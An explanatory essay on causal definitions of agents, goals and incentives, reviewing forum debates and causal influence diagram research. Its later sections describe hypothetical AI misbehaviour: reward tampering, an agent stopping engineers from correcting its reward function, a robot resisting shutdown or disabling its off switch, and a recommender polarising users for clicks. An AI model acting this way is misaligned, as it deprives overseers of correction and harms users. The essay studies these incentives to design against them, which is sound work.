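# Causal definitions of agents, incentives and power-seeking, and the forum disputes behind them

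## The forum disputes about agency and goals, and the basics of causal models

An agent is a system that acts in order to bring something about. Economists treat firms and shoppers as agents, and computer scientists use the word for programs that choose actions to earn a reward. In AI safety, it matters which systems count as agents, because one common argument for danger from advanced AI applies only to systems with goals. The researcher Rohin Shah set out that argument in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018): a very intelligent system will make long-term plans to achieve its goals, and it will work against people if those goals differ even slightly from what they wanted.

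From about 2018, writers on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for technical research, argued over what agents and goals are. They wrote mostly in ordinary prose, with thought experiments about bottle caps, trees and twitching robots. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and at several universities later defined some of these notions mathematically. Many of the definitions use causal models, which represent how some variables determine others.

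Six disputes lie behind that work: whether agency is a matter of behaviour or internal structure, whether it means anything to say a system has a goal, where an agent ends and its environment begins, when training makes a system try to influence something, whether capable agents seek power by default, and what it would mean for an AI system to accept correction.

### Behaviour or internal structure

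In machine learning, engineers choose an objective function, which scores how well a model does, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the score. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when the resulting model is itself an optimiser. They defined an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Planning programs meet this definition, and so do learning algorithms, since they search through possible parameters. If training produces a model that runs such a search, they call the model a "mesa-optimiser" (from the Greek for "below") and the function that guides its search its "mesa-objective".

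Hubinger and colleagues argue that whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its inputs and outputs. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it runs no search. The optimiser is the designer, who searched through possible designs for one that would hold the water in. Similarly, training makes image classifiers' errors rare, but the classifiers generally do no optimising themselves.

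Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) starts from physics instead. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve from a wide range of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, towards a smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when disturbed on the way. One of its examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting an estimate in the direction that reduces an error. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it still converges on the same answer, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong result. A team building a house behaves similarly, because the builders will put back a wall that an intruder takes down at night. Billiard balls in motion don't meet the definition, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. Nor does a satellite, which stays in whatever new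 orbit a push gives it.

Both definitions exclude the bottle cap, though for different reasons. In Flint's terms, the target set is no smaller than the basin, since the water starts inside the bottle and stays there. If a molecule gets out, nothing brings it back in. The definitions differ on trees. Flint's definition counts a tree as an optimising system because it keeps growing towards its full size after losing a branch, and can even sprout a new trunk from the stump. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that plants are not "trying" to achieve anything and merely carry out heuristics that evolution selected.

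This clash is partly over words. Flint treated goal-directed agents as a smaller class within the optimising systems. The class includes a robot whose goal is to move a ball, but not the tree. He gave no exact criterion for membership.

Each approach also has drawbacks. To apply the structural definition, an investigator must look inside the system and recognise a search and an objective. Hubinger and colleagues conceded in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. Shah doubted both. He argued that many humans are goal-directed although their brains contain no built-in goal that they use to choose actions, and that a program that searches its options for one beginning with the letter "A" does not seem goal-directed. Flint's definition can be applied without looking inside the system, but someone has to choose the target set and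 the disturbances that count, and the answer is a matter of degree, not a yes or no.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger called optimisation notoriously difficult to define and mentioned two other attempts, Flint's post and the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarises Dennett as holding that a system is an agent if it is useful to understand its behaviour as an attempt to optimise an objective. This definition is behavioural, and it depends partly on what is useful to the observer.

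Kenton and colleagues propose a causal definition of agents and also discuss two characterisations from the forums. In 2020, Richard Ngo listed six properties of goal-directed systems: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. The list fits a person much better than a tree, and each item leaves room for interpretation. In his 2021 post "Saving time", Scott Garrabrant described agents as ways for the future to influence the past. This influence runs through the agent's model of the future. For example, a person carries an umbrella this morning because she expects rain this afternoon.

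### Whether "it has a goal" says anything

The dispute about goals grew out of decision theory. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with, but less money. Results of this kind are called coherence arguments. The best known theorem in the area, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy a few axioms chooses as if to maximise the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Some readers concluded that a superintelligent system would make no exploitable mistakes that humans could notice, so it would look to humans like an expected utility maximiser, and that such maximisers are dangerous.

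Shah (2018) replied in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that this proves too much, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Given any policy (a rule that fixes an action for each possible history of observations and actions), one can define a utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy earns 1 at every step, and a policy that ever does anything else earns less. A robot that constantly twitches therefore perfectly maximises the function that rewards those twitches. Nobody can exploit the robot either, since it already earns the maximum utility at every step.

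The construction works because the utility function is defined over whole histories, so it can reward an action merely for being the one that the policy prescribes. A utility function defined only over snapshots of the world at a given time could not do this. Shah considered restricting utility functions to snapshots but rejected the idea, arguing that snapshots cannot capture everything people care about and that there is no reason to assume an AI system would value only snapshots. He allowed that a system that explicitly represents and maximises a utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write down is likely to be fairly simple.

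Hubinger and colleagues made a similar observation. They distinguished a system's mesa-objective from its "behavioral objective", which is the objective an ideal observer would infer from the system's behavior. By this definition, even a brick has the behavioral objective of behaving like a brick, but knowing this isn't useful.

Shah's answer was that a claim about goals is informative if it predicts behaviour in new situations. Suppose two programs play noughts and crosses perfectly. One reads the rules and runs the minimax algorithm, which finds the best move by assuming that the opponent will make the best replies. The other looks up each move in a table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The minimax program then plays the new game perfectly, while the table program loses to almost anyone. Saying that the minimax program is trying to win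 predicts that it will adapt to the new rules, which its past games alone could not support.

Shah acknowledged that the proposal has a gap, because the table also "pursues" the goal of following the table. To exclude such goals, one must say which goals count. Shah said he did not know how to draw that line in theory, although human well-being should count and choosing actions that begin with "A" should not.

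A commenter under the post suggested that the goal-directed behaviour might have taken place when somebody made or specified the table. Shah agreed that the table must have been chosen from all possible tables because of some goal, but said that this goal need not be inside the AI system. It is still unsettled whether the creation process, meaning the training, design or evolution that produced a system, should count as part of the agent.

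Critics mostly accepted the construction but disputed its importance. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, called the argument technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued against Shah that coherence arguments do give reason to expect goal-directed AI, because they imply a pressure in that direction. Grace also rejected the idea that the two sides merely use a word differently. Some behaviour poses no dire risk to humanity, so a notion of goal-directedness that fits every behaviour cannot by itself imply such a risk.

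Shah agreed that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot, but he pointed out that this is a fact about the people and processes that build AI systems and doesn't follow from any theorem about coherent choice. A commenter under his earlier post argued from such facts that some humans have goals and will be tempted to build artificial agents that pursue those goals better than they can, and that their rivals will build agents in response. If nobody knows by then how to specify goals correctly, the outcome could be catastrophic. This argument doesn't need a coherence theorem, but it also doesn't clarify what a goal is.

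### Where the agent ends and its environment begins

Textbook models separate the agent from its environment, with observations passing to the agent and actions passing back to the environment. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski criticized this separation in "Embedded Agency". A real agent is made of the same physical material as its surroundings. As Flint recounts their argument, an agent that treats its own thinking as separate from the world will struggle to reason about improving that thinking. It will also struggle to reason about actions it won't take, since the laws that govern the environment also govern its choice.

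Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, illustrated the boundary problem with a human liver. A person working to make money would stop if their liver failed, so he asked whether the liver is an optimiser with the goal of making money. He meant this as a challenge to an earlier definition by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which identifies optimisation by outcomes that rank high in an agent's preferences and would be unlikely to arise spontaneously. Flint declined to answer yes or no. He wrote that the person and the economy together are an optimising system, and that asking which part does the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

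Flint proposed two properties of optimising systems, duality and retargetability. Duality is the extent to which an observer can separate the part that optimises from the part being optimised. A robot moving a vase is highly dualistic, and a tree is not. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a new target. Altering a few memory cells could make the robot move the vase to another spot, but no such change would make a ball roll to a different place in a valley. A tree is in between, because someone would have to edit the genetic code in all of its cells at once to give its leaves a new shape.

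Kenton and colleagues praised the proposal but found that it leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent. They argued that retargetability does not obviously help, because changing almost any variable in a causal model changes the distribution of outcomes, so by that test nearly every variable would count as a decision-maker.

### When training makes a system try to influence something

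Suppose engineers train a program to recommend videos by rewarding it for clicks, and its recommendations change what its users like. Is the program trying to change their tastes, or is the change a side effect?

Hubinger and colleagues supplied terms for such cases. A system's purpose is what its makers or its training optimised it to do, and its goal is what it optimises for, if anything. In their example of how the two can differ, training rewards a program for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The program may learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and either would explain its behaviour there. Its behaviour in a maze with blue doors and some red objects would show which it had learned. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet some people decide not to have children.

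So neither the reward for clicks nor the observed change in users establishes that the video program aims to change them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a system is trying to influence a variable only if it would adapt its behaviour when its actions affected the world differently. To apply this counterfactual test to the video program, we would ask what it would recommend if a shift in users' tastes no longer produced extra clicks. The answer may depend on whether engineers retrain the program after the change, which raises the problem of the creation process again.

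### Whether capable agents seek power

Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that AI systems of many designs would develop similar tendencies, such as acquiring resources and protecting themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), arguing that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, because those means help with almost any goal. This claim is called instrumental convergence.

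Shah pointed out that Omohundro's argument starts from the premise that an artificial intelligence, by definition, "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". Omohundro then argued that such a system would want to be rational, would condense its goals into a utility function, and would protect that function from modification. Someone who doubts that a capable system must have goals can accept every later step and still doubt the conclusion.

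For the same reason, Shah treated the pursuit of power as a consequence of having a long-term goal and did not include it in the definition of goal-directedness. He wrote that an intelligent system that does not accumulate resources is possible in principle.

The phrase "by default" is also ambiguous. It could refer to most of the goals that a mathematician can write down or to the goals that training produces, and a result about one may not apply to the other. "Power" had no agreed measure until Alexander Turner and co-authors proposed one, which they called POWER.

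### What corrigibility is

A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent its owner from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Corrigibility is the disposition to accept correction or shutdown instead, without improperly influencing one's overseers. "Corrigibility", a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and co-authors, introduced the problem. It describes a corrigible system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite ordinary incentives to resist.

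Much of the difficulty is in deciding what "improperly" means. Few people would object if a system influenced its overseers by truthfully warning them that a shutdown would damage equipment, but most would object if it chose which true things to tell them so that they never shut it down. It is also unclear whose corrections count. A commenter under *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* wanted systems that would follow "a sane external operator" and refuse an attacker, which requires the system to tell the two apart.

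Writers also disagreed on whether a corrigible system has goals. Another commenter in the thread asked in what sense "do what this other agent likes" is not a goal. The person who replied dropped the label "not goal-directed" for such systems, but maintained that an AI system that takes its goals from other agents differs importantly from one with its own goals.

### Variables, arrows and interventions

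Many of the later definitions are based on structural causal models. Such a model is a set of variables, each with an equation that computes it from its direct causes and random noise. If the equation for V depends on W, then W is a parent of V, and the causal graph has an arrow from W to V. The equation for V has the form V = f(parents of V, noise).

Kenton and colleagues use an example with three variables. A mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. Call the choice D. There is ice on the floor, so the mouse's final position X matches its choice with probability p = 0.75 and is the opposite square otherwise. Cheese lies in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise. The mouse's utility U is 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it does not. The graph is D → X → U, with these equations:

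- X = D if the mouse keeps its footing, and the opposite square if it slips.
- U = 1 if X is the square with the cheese, and 0 otherwise.

Slipping is the noise in the first equation, and the location of the cheese is the noise in the second. D has no fixed equation until the mouse adopts a policy, the rule that turns what it observes into an action. This mouse observes nothing before it moves, so its policy is left, right, or a random mixture of the two. The best policy is the one with the highest expected utility. Going right finds the cheese if the mouse keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. Its expected utility is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 for going left.

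Observing a variable means learning its value while every equation stays in place. Intervening on a variable replaces its equation. For example, do(X = right) replaces X's equation with the constant "right", as if an experimenter had picked up the mouse and put it in the right-hand square. Suppose the mouse makes its choice, D, by a fair coin flip. Someone who observes the mouse on the right can infer with probability 0.75 that it chose right. If they put it there themselves, the probability stays at 0.5, because the intervention cuts the arrow from D to X.

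A soft intervention replaces an equation with another equation instead of a constant. Moving most of the cheese to the left, so that q falls from 0.9 to 0.1, is a soft intervention on U. Making the floor so slippery that p falls from 0.75 to 0.25 is a soft intervention on X. Either change reverses the best policy, and the two together restore it:

| Keeps its footing (p) | Cheese on the right (q) | Expected utility, going right | Expected utility, going left |
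|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

With decision-makers in the model, the timing of an intervention matters. If the cheese moves before the mouse settles on a policy, and the mouse can learn of the move over repeated trials, the mouse switches to the left and still finds the cheese 70 per cent of the time. If the cheese moves after the mouse has settled, the mouse still goes right and its success rate drops to 30 per cent. Kenton and colleagues call the first a pre-policy intervention and the second a post-policy intervention. Shah's reversal of the rules of noughts and crosses fits the same scheme, as a soft intervention on the utility. The minimax program changes its policy because it reads the rules before it plays, while the table's policy stays the same.

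Marking D as a decision and U as a utility turns the graph into a causal influence diagram, which researchers can use to identify some of the mouse's incentives.

### When a definition resolves a dispute

A formal definition *settles* a dispute if both sides can accept it and it answers the question that divided them. It *moves* the dispute if the same disagreement reappears over an input the definition needs, and it *sidesteps* the dispute if it answers a different question.

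Every definition needs inputs, but a dispute moves to an input only when the original opponents would disagree about it for their original reasons. Most inputs don't have this problem. In the mouse model, anyone can estimate the inputs p and q by counting slips and looking for cheese. But the label "decision" on D is also an input, and someone who doubts that the mouse chooses anything will doubt the label too. Kenton and colleagues observe that modellers often assume their causal model without much justification. Moving a dispute can still be progress if the new question is easier to test than the old one.

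Agreeing on a definition is also not enough to settle a dispute, because two people can define a goal the same way and still expect different behaviour from the same AI system. Grace's appeal to what people expect to happen is therefore a useful check.

The forum posts contain an example of each outcome. Shah's construction settled the narrow point that a system can maximise some utility function without being goal-directed, which even a critic such as Fernandez granted. Shah's account of goals as predictions changed the larger question from whether a system has a goal to which goals count. Flint openly sidestepped Filan's question about the liver by proposing to ask about the whole system instead. An engineer who needs to know which component to inspect or switch off would still want an answer to Filan's question.

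## Reading an agent's incentives from a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph in which the modeller has marked each variable as a decision, a utility or a chance variable. The mouse on the ice is a small example, with its choice D, position X and utility U. Even without probabilities, the diagram shows something about what a decision-maker could gain by knowing or changing each variable.

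*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines four concepts for reading an agent's incentives from a causal influence diagram. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, a forum post about the research, presents them as four questions: what the agent wants to know before it decides, which changes in its environment optimal agents respond to, what the agent wants to control, and what it is both interested in controlling and able to control.

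### From a drawing to a model

Arrows into chance and utility variables still mark direct causes, but an arrow into a decision is an information link, which means the agent observes the variable at the arrow's tail before it chooses. The graph has no cycles, so an agent cannot observe a consequence of its decision before making it. Utility variables have no outgoing arrows.

A structural causal influence model adds an equation and an independent source of noise to the diagram for every variable except the decisions. The agent's policy supplies the equations for the decisions, which turns the model into an ordinary structural causal model where we can calculate the effect of an intervention. If a diagram has several utility variables, an optimal policy maximises their expected total.

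All four concepts depend on what optimal policies do or achieve. They therefore ignore the agent's internal workings and assume that it is capable enough to find a good policy. For this reason, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from the same group, says that incentives predict behaviour only imperfectly.

### Value of information

Suppose the mouse could smell where the cheese was before moving. We can draw the cheese's location as a chance variable C with an arrow to U. Without the smell, the mouse does best by going right, and it finds the cheese with probability 0.70. With the smell, it heads for the cheese and reaches it if it keeps its footing, which happens with probability 0.75. So the location has a value of information of 0.05.

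In general, let V* be the highest expected utility that any policy can achieve. A variable X that the decision does not affect has positive value of information if

V*(with the link X → D) > V*(without the link X → D).

The graphical test checks whether observing X could give the agent information about a utility it can affect, beyond what it already observes. It uses d-separation, a rule for determining whether information can flow along a path between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. If A causes B and B causes C, or if B causes both A and C, learning B blocks the flow between A and C. If A and C both cause B, the path is blocked until someone learns B or one of its effects. For example, burglars and earthquakes can both set off an alarm. They are otherwise unrelated, but once you know the alarm rang, ruling out an earthquake makes a burglar more likely. X can have value of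 information only if, given the decision and the agent's other observations, an unblocked path connects X to a utility that the decision affects.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat to become fitter. The right amount depends on physical activity, which the program can't observe. It sees a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance based only on that count. The step count is useful because it reflects activity, but the distance estimate adds no further information, so the link from the estimate to the decision is called nonrequisite. Erasing every nonrequisite link produces a reduced graph, which two of the other tests need.

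Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), explains when such a test is sound and complete. A test is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive for a graph, no model with that graph has the incentive. It is complete if, whenever it fails to rule out an incentive, at least one model with that graph has it. All four concepts have tests that are sound and complete for diagrams with one decision.

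A graph therefore shows only which incentives are possible. If the graph has no suitable path, the modeller can rule out an incentive without knowing any probabilities. If there is such a path, the equations determine whether the incentive exists.

### Response incentives and the grade predictor

A response incentive is present on a variable when every optimal policy reacts to changes in it. Formally, for every optimal policy there must be some intervention do(X = x), and some setting of the noise, for which

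D under do(X = x) ≠ D without the intervention.

The intervention is post-policy, meaning that the policy stays fixed during it. The graphical test is whether the reduced graph contains a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from X to the decision.

The standard example is a university that uses a program to predict applicants' grades and decides whom to admit based on the predictions. In the hypothetical population, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their university grade. Gender affects none of these. The program sees each applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction.

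Gender is nonrequisite here because it is unrelated to the grade. Erasing its link to the prediction leaves no path from gender to the prediction, so there is no response incentive on gender. Race still has a path to the prediction through the high school. If students from one school usually get higher grades than students from another, an accurate predictor must treat the schools differently. Had an applicant's race been different, they might have attended a different school and received a different prediction.

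Race is not an input to the program, and adding it would not help, because once the school is known, race provides no further information about the grade. Race therefore has no value of information in this graph, although every optimal policy may respond to it. An engineer who removed race from the inputs and checked only whether restoring it would improve the program's performance would miss this response.

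Carey and colleagues connected response incentives to counterfactual fairness, which requires that the decision about a person would stay the same if a protected attribute, such as their gender, were different. They proved that some optimal policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute if and only if there is no response incentive on it. If there is no response incentive on gender, a predictor could ignore gender without losing accuracy, but a trained predictor may still use it.

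A response incentive on race does not establish that the response is unfair. Some writers accept an influence that runs through a legitimate factor, so they would ask whether the choice of high school is one. In some settings a response incentive is desirable. For example, overseers want a system's decision to depend on a command to shut down.

### Value of control, and why the 2019 definition changed

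A variable has positive value of control if the agent could do better by choosing how that variable behaves. If g is a soft intervention on X, then X has value of control if

max over π and g of E[U under π and g] > max over π of E[U under π],

where π is the agent's policy. If the mouse could always have the cheese put on the right, its chance of finding it would rise from 0.70 to 0.75. The graphical test is whether the reduced graph has a directed path from X to a utility.

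Value of control and value of information often go together, but some variables in the fitness example have only one of them. The state of the user's gym clothes has only value of information. Exercise makes the clothes dirty, so the program could learn something about the user's activity by seeing them, but making them dirty would not improve anyone's fitness. The tracker's designer has only value of control if the program already knows everything about the tracker's firmware. Learning about the designer would then be useless, but a better designer might have made a more accurate tracker.

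In 2019, Everitt and colleagues called value of control an "intervention incentive" and value of information an "observation incentive". Carey and colleagues objected a year later that these names covered things an agent cannot do. For example, a chess program would gain if its opponent resigned at once, so under the 2019 definition it has an intervention incentive on resignation even if none of its moves could cause one. A pilot would have an observation incentive for altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair. Control and information do have value in these cases, but that value overstates the incentives that shape the agent's policy. The 2021 paper returned to the older names from decision analysis and introduced new concepts for what an agent can respond to or influence.

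The 2019 paper had anticipated part of this objection. It noted that, taken literally, a model that places a variable outside the agent's influence implies that the agent cannot affect it. But models are approximations, and an agent may have more influence than the modeller realised. One of the paper's examples is a poker player who sneaks a look at an opponent's cards. Value of control is still useful because it identifies what an agent would exploit if the modeller had left out an arrow.

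### Instrumental control incentives

An instrumental control incentive is present on a variable when the agent's decision can change its utility by way of that variable. To define this, we need to separate the effect that passes through X from every other effect of the decision. Let X(d) be the value X would have had if the agent had chosen d. Let U[X(d)] be the utility if the agent follows its policy as usual but X takes the value X(d). There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some possible observation c and some alternative decision d such that

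E[U[X(d)] given c] ≠ E[U given c].

The forum post *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, describes this as giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. The incentive is present if changing the first copy changes the agent's utility.

The mouse's optimal decision is to go right, which has an expected utility of 0.70. If its position were what it would have been after choosing left, its expected utility would be 0.30. So the mouse has an instrumental control incentive on its position. It has none on the cheese's location, because its choice doesn't affect where the cheese is.

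The graphical test is whether a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility (D → … → X → … → U). The test is sound because, without such a path, either the decision can't change X or X can't change the utility, so the two expectations above must be equal.

To prove completeness, Carey and colleagues constructed a model for any graph that has such a path. Each variable after the decision on the path copies the one before it, and all variables off the path are zero. The decision is 0 or 1 and the utility equals it, so the optimal choice is 1. If X instead took the value it would have had after a choice of 0, the utility would drop to 0. So the model has an instrumental control incentive on X.

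### The content recommender

The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that a program rewarded for clicks could change people to make them more predictable, so that it could send them things they would click on. The 2021 paper modelled this problem with a program that chooses posts to show a user. The posts (D) affect the user's later opinions (O) and the number of clicks (U), and the opinions also affect the clicks. The graph contains the path D → O → U, so an instrumental control incentive on opinions is possible.

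Whether it is present depends on the numbers, and the ones here are illustrative. The program shows either an apolitical or a political post. The apolitical post does not change the user's opinions, and the user clicks on it with probability 0.35. The political post polarises the user with probability 0.6. A user it polarises clicks on it with probability 0.5, and a user it does not polarise clicks on it with probability 0.3.

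The political post therefore gets 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42 expected clicks, more than the apolitical post, so showing it is optimal. Now suppose the program shows the political post but the user's opinion stays as the apolitical post would have left it. The expected number of clicks falls to 0.30. Since 0.42 and 0.30 differ, there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion. Here the incentive also determines which post the program shows, because without polarisation the apolitical post would get more expected clicks, 0.35 compared with 0.30.

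With different click probabilities, the instrumental control incentive can disappear even though the path D → O → U remains. Suppose users click on the apolitical post with probability 0.45, whatever their opinions. That post is then optimal, and polarising the user would not change how many clicks it gets.

The word "control" also covers leaving something unchanged. Suppose instead that users click on the apolitical post with probability 0.45, or 0.25 if they are polarised. Showing the apolitical post is still optimal, but if opinions changed as they would after a political post, the apolitical post's expected clicks would fall to 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.33. The program therefore has an instrumental control incentive on opinion, even though its best policy is to leave opinion unchanged.

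The proposed redesign rewards the program for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. Posts can still change opinions, but opinions no longer affect the program's utility, so the diagram has no path from the decision through opinion to utility. With the first set of numbers, the model predicts 0.35 clicks for the apolitical post and 0.30 for the political one, so the program chooses the apolitical post. The platform gets fewer clicks as a result, 0.35 instead of 0.42.

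Carey and colleagues pointed out that the redesign fails if the prediction model has learned the effect of changing opinions. If engineers fitted it to records of users whom political posts had polarised, it might predict 0.42 clicks for the political post. The program would then choose that post again, even though the graph contains no instrumental control incentive on opinion. In a feed where opinions change over many posts, the engineers could avoid this by training the model on users who had each seen only one post. More generally, the absence of an incentive on a variable is reassuring only if no other variable is a proxy for it.

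### Cutting a path

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if its decision can influence the variable and the variable can influence its utility. Designers can remove the incentive by cutting either link. The recommender's redesign cuts the link from opinions to utility.

A program that answers questions about the future can affect what it predicts. If a respected program predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may lose confidence and the company may fail. A program rewarded for correct predictions could therefore gain by making self-fulfilling ones. Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper analysed Stuart Armstrong's proposal to let people read the program's answers at some times and reward its accuracy at others.

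Armstrong's solution, the counterfactual oracle, uses a biased coin to choose between two modes. In one, people read the answer but the program's reward is always zero. In the other, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later compares it with what happened and gives a reward of 1 or −1. The program can therefore gain reward only when its answer can't affect the world. In the second mode the state of the world still has value of control, so the 2019 paper had to explain that the program had an incentive to influence the world but no means of doing so. Under the 2021 definition, neither mode has an instrumental control incentive on the state of the world.

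The same approach applies to reward tampering. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to choose actions that earn a high reward. A reward function calculates that reward. If the program can change the function, it may earn a high reward without doing its task. This is conceivable even in simple environments. The 2019 paper cited a demonstration in which certain sequences of moves in a Super Mario game made the game run arbitrary code.

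"Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning", by Everitt and co-authors (*Synthese*, 2021), analyses how a program could gain reward by changing its reward function. If the program's action A can change the reward function F, and F determines a later reward R, then the path A → F → R permits an instrumental control incentive on F. One remedy is current-reward-function optimisation, in which the program uses its current reward function to score predicted outcomes, so changing F can no longer raise the score directly.

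However, an indirect path can remain. Suppose the future version of F determines the program's later actions. Those actions affect the outcomes the program is scoring now, so it may benefit from keeping F as it is. That could include stopping its engineers from correcting a mistake in F. The remedy would then replace an incentive to change the reward function with an incentive to protect it, which is a problem for corrigibility.

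In 2022, Sebastian Farquhar and co-authors proposed a general method called path-specific objectives. Designers name a variable that they don't want the system to use, such as the user's opinion, and reward each action only for the utility it produces by other routes. One way to do this is to calculate what would happen if that variable had the value it would take after some baseline action. Carey treats several earlier safety proposals as instances of this method.

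Removing the incentive does not always prevent the influence. The table compares the original recommender with a variant in which unpolarised users click on the political post with probability 0.4 instead of 0.3. Both sets of numbers are illustrative, and the baseline action is showing the apolitical post.

| | Original numbers | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical post | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Political post, opinion free to change | 0.42 | 0.46 |
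| Political post, opinion held at the baseline | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Best post when the reward is actual clicks | political | political |
| Best post under the path-specific objective | apolitical | political |

In the variant, the program shows the political post even under the path-specific objective, because people click on it more anyway. The post still polarises 60 per cent of the users who see it, but now as a side effect. Carey's thesis adds the impact incentive, which covers variables that an agent's optimal behaviour influences, whether or not the influence is useful to the agent. A platform that wants to prevent polarisation, whatever its cause, needs to address such side effects as well.

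More recently, *MONA* (2025) applied the test for instrumental control incentives to the training method it describes, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent chooses each action partly for the rewards that will follow many steps later. An agent trained with MONA chooses each action for the immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The paper uses the test to prove that a MONA agent, when taking an action, has no instrumental control incentive on later states and rewards. This result holds for every model with the paper's graph. The paper also states that the ordinary agent "has a control incentive" on all later states and rewards, which is too strong, because the test shows only that the graph permits those incentives.

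### What the analysis needs and leaves out

The results above apply to diagrams with one decision, but many agents make a series of decisions and interact with other agents. In their forum post, Everitt and colleagues discussed two ways to apply the single-decision analysis to these cases. A modeller can fix the policies behind every decision but one, or treat a single agent's whole policy as one decision. The drawback of fixing policies is that real ones adapt. For example, extra information can leave an agent worse off if its opponent in a game knows about it and becomes more cautious. Treating the policy as one decision works only for a single agent, and it hides which decision an incentive belongs to.

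They also acknowledged that the single-decision test can give a misleading answer for an actor-critic system, in which one component chooses actions and another scores them. The component that chooses actions can behave as if it were trying to control its environment without meeting the definition. The researcher Paul Christiano used this case to object to causal accounts of agents.

The analysis also takes the graph as given. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls it "descriptive" for this reason, and contrasts it with installing an incentive mechanism in a running system and measuring whether behaviour changes. The 2019 paper made a related point about an admissions dispute at Berkeley, where the university admitted a smaller share of women than of men because women had applied to more competitive departments. A university could consider an applicant's choice of department to fill each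 department with the right number of students, or to covertly admit fewer women. The two universities would use the same information but have different utilities, and an outsider might not be able to tell them apart. Engineers at least know the objective they are training a machine learning system on, but they may still misjudge what its outputs can affect.

Finally, a graph doesn't show how strong an incentive is. It gives the same result whether polarising a user increases expected clicks by 0.12 or by a millionth. With a full set of equations, the modeller can calculate the size of the effect, but the definition depends only on whether it is zero. The definition of a response incentive is similarly coarse, because it covers both a system that obeys a command to switch off and one that responds to the command by disabling its off switch. The authors wrote that further work might determine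 when an agent will respond appropriately.

### Whether the recommender is trying to change its users

Carey presents the instrumental control incentive as an attempt to formalise the idea that an agent has an incentive to "try" to influence a variable. This settles the earlier dispute about side effects in some cases. If both sides agree on a graph in which opinions have no effect on the program's utility, a change in opinions can't help the program achieve that utility. They can also agree on what would change this conclusion, such as a prediction model that reflected the effect of polarisation.

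When the path exists, though, the definition can give a different result from the counterfactual test that Kenton and colleagues suggested, which is whether the system would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. In the variant in the table, there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion because polarisation raises the expected clicks from 0.40 to 0.46. But the program would still choose the political post if posts had no effect on opinions. Someone who thinks that trying to polarise users means choosing a post *because* it polarises them would say that this program isn't trying to. Later causal definitions of intention address whether an effect is the reason for a choice.

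The larger disagreement is about how to label the graph. Like the program in the maze with red doors, a recommender may learn a different goal from the one its engineers rewarded. If they train it on clicks, it might learn to pursue clicks or merely to repeat the kinds of post that earned clicks in the past. If the modeller marks clicks as the utility, the analysis shows what an ideal click-maximiser could gain by changing opinions, but not whether the trained recommender is a click-maximiser.

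The 2019 paper partly acknowledged this. A footnote compared influence diagrams to Dennett's intentional stance and ordinary causal graphs to his physical stance. Anyone who marks a decision and a utility is therefore already treating the system as an agent. Carey and colleagues also recommended using the method to evaluate whole training regimes instead of individual trained models. This use is more defensible because engineers can compare two objectives before they train anything.

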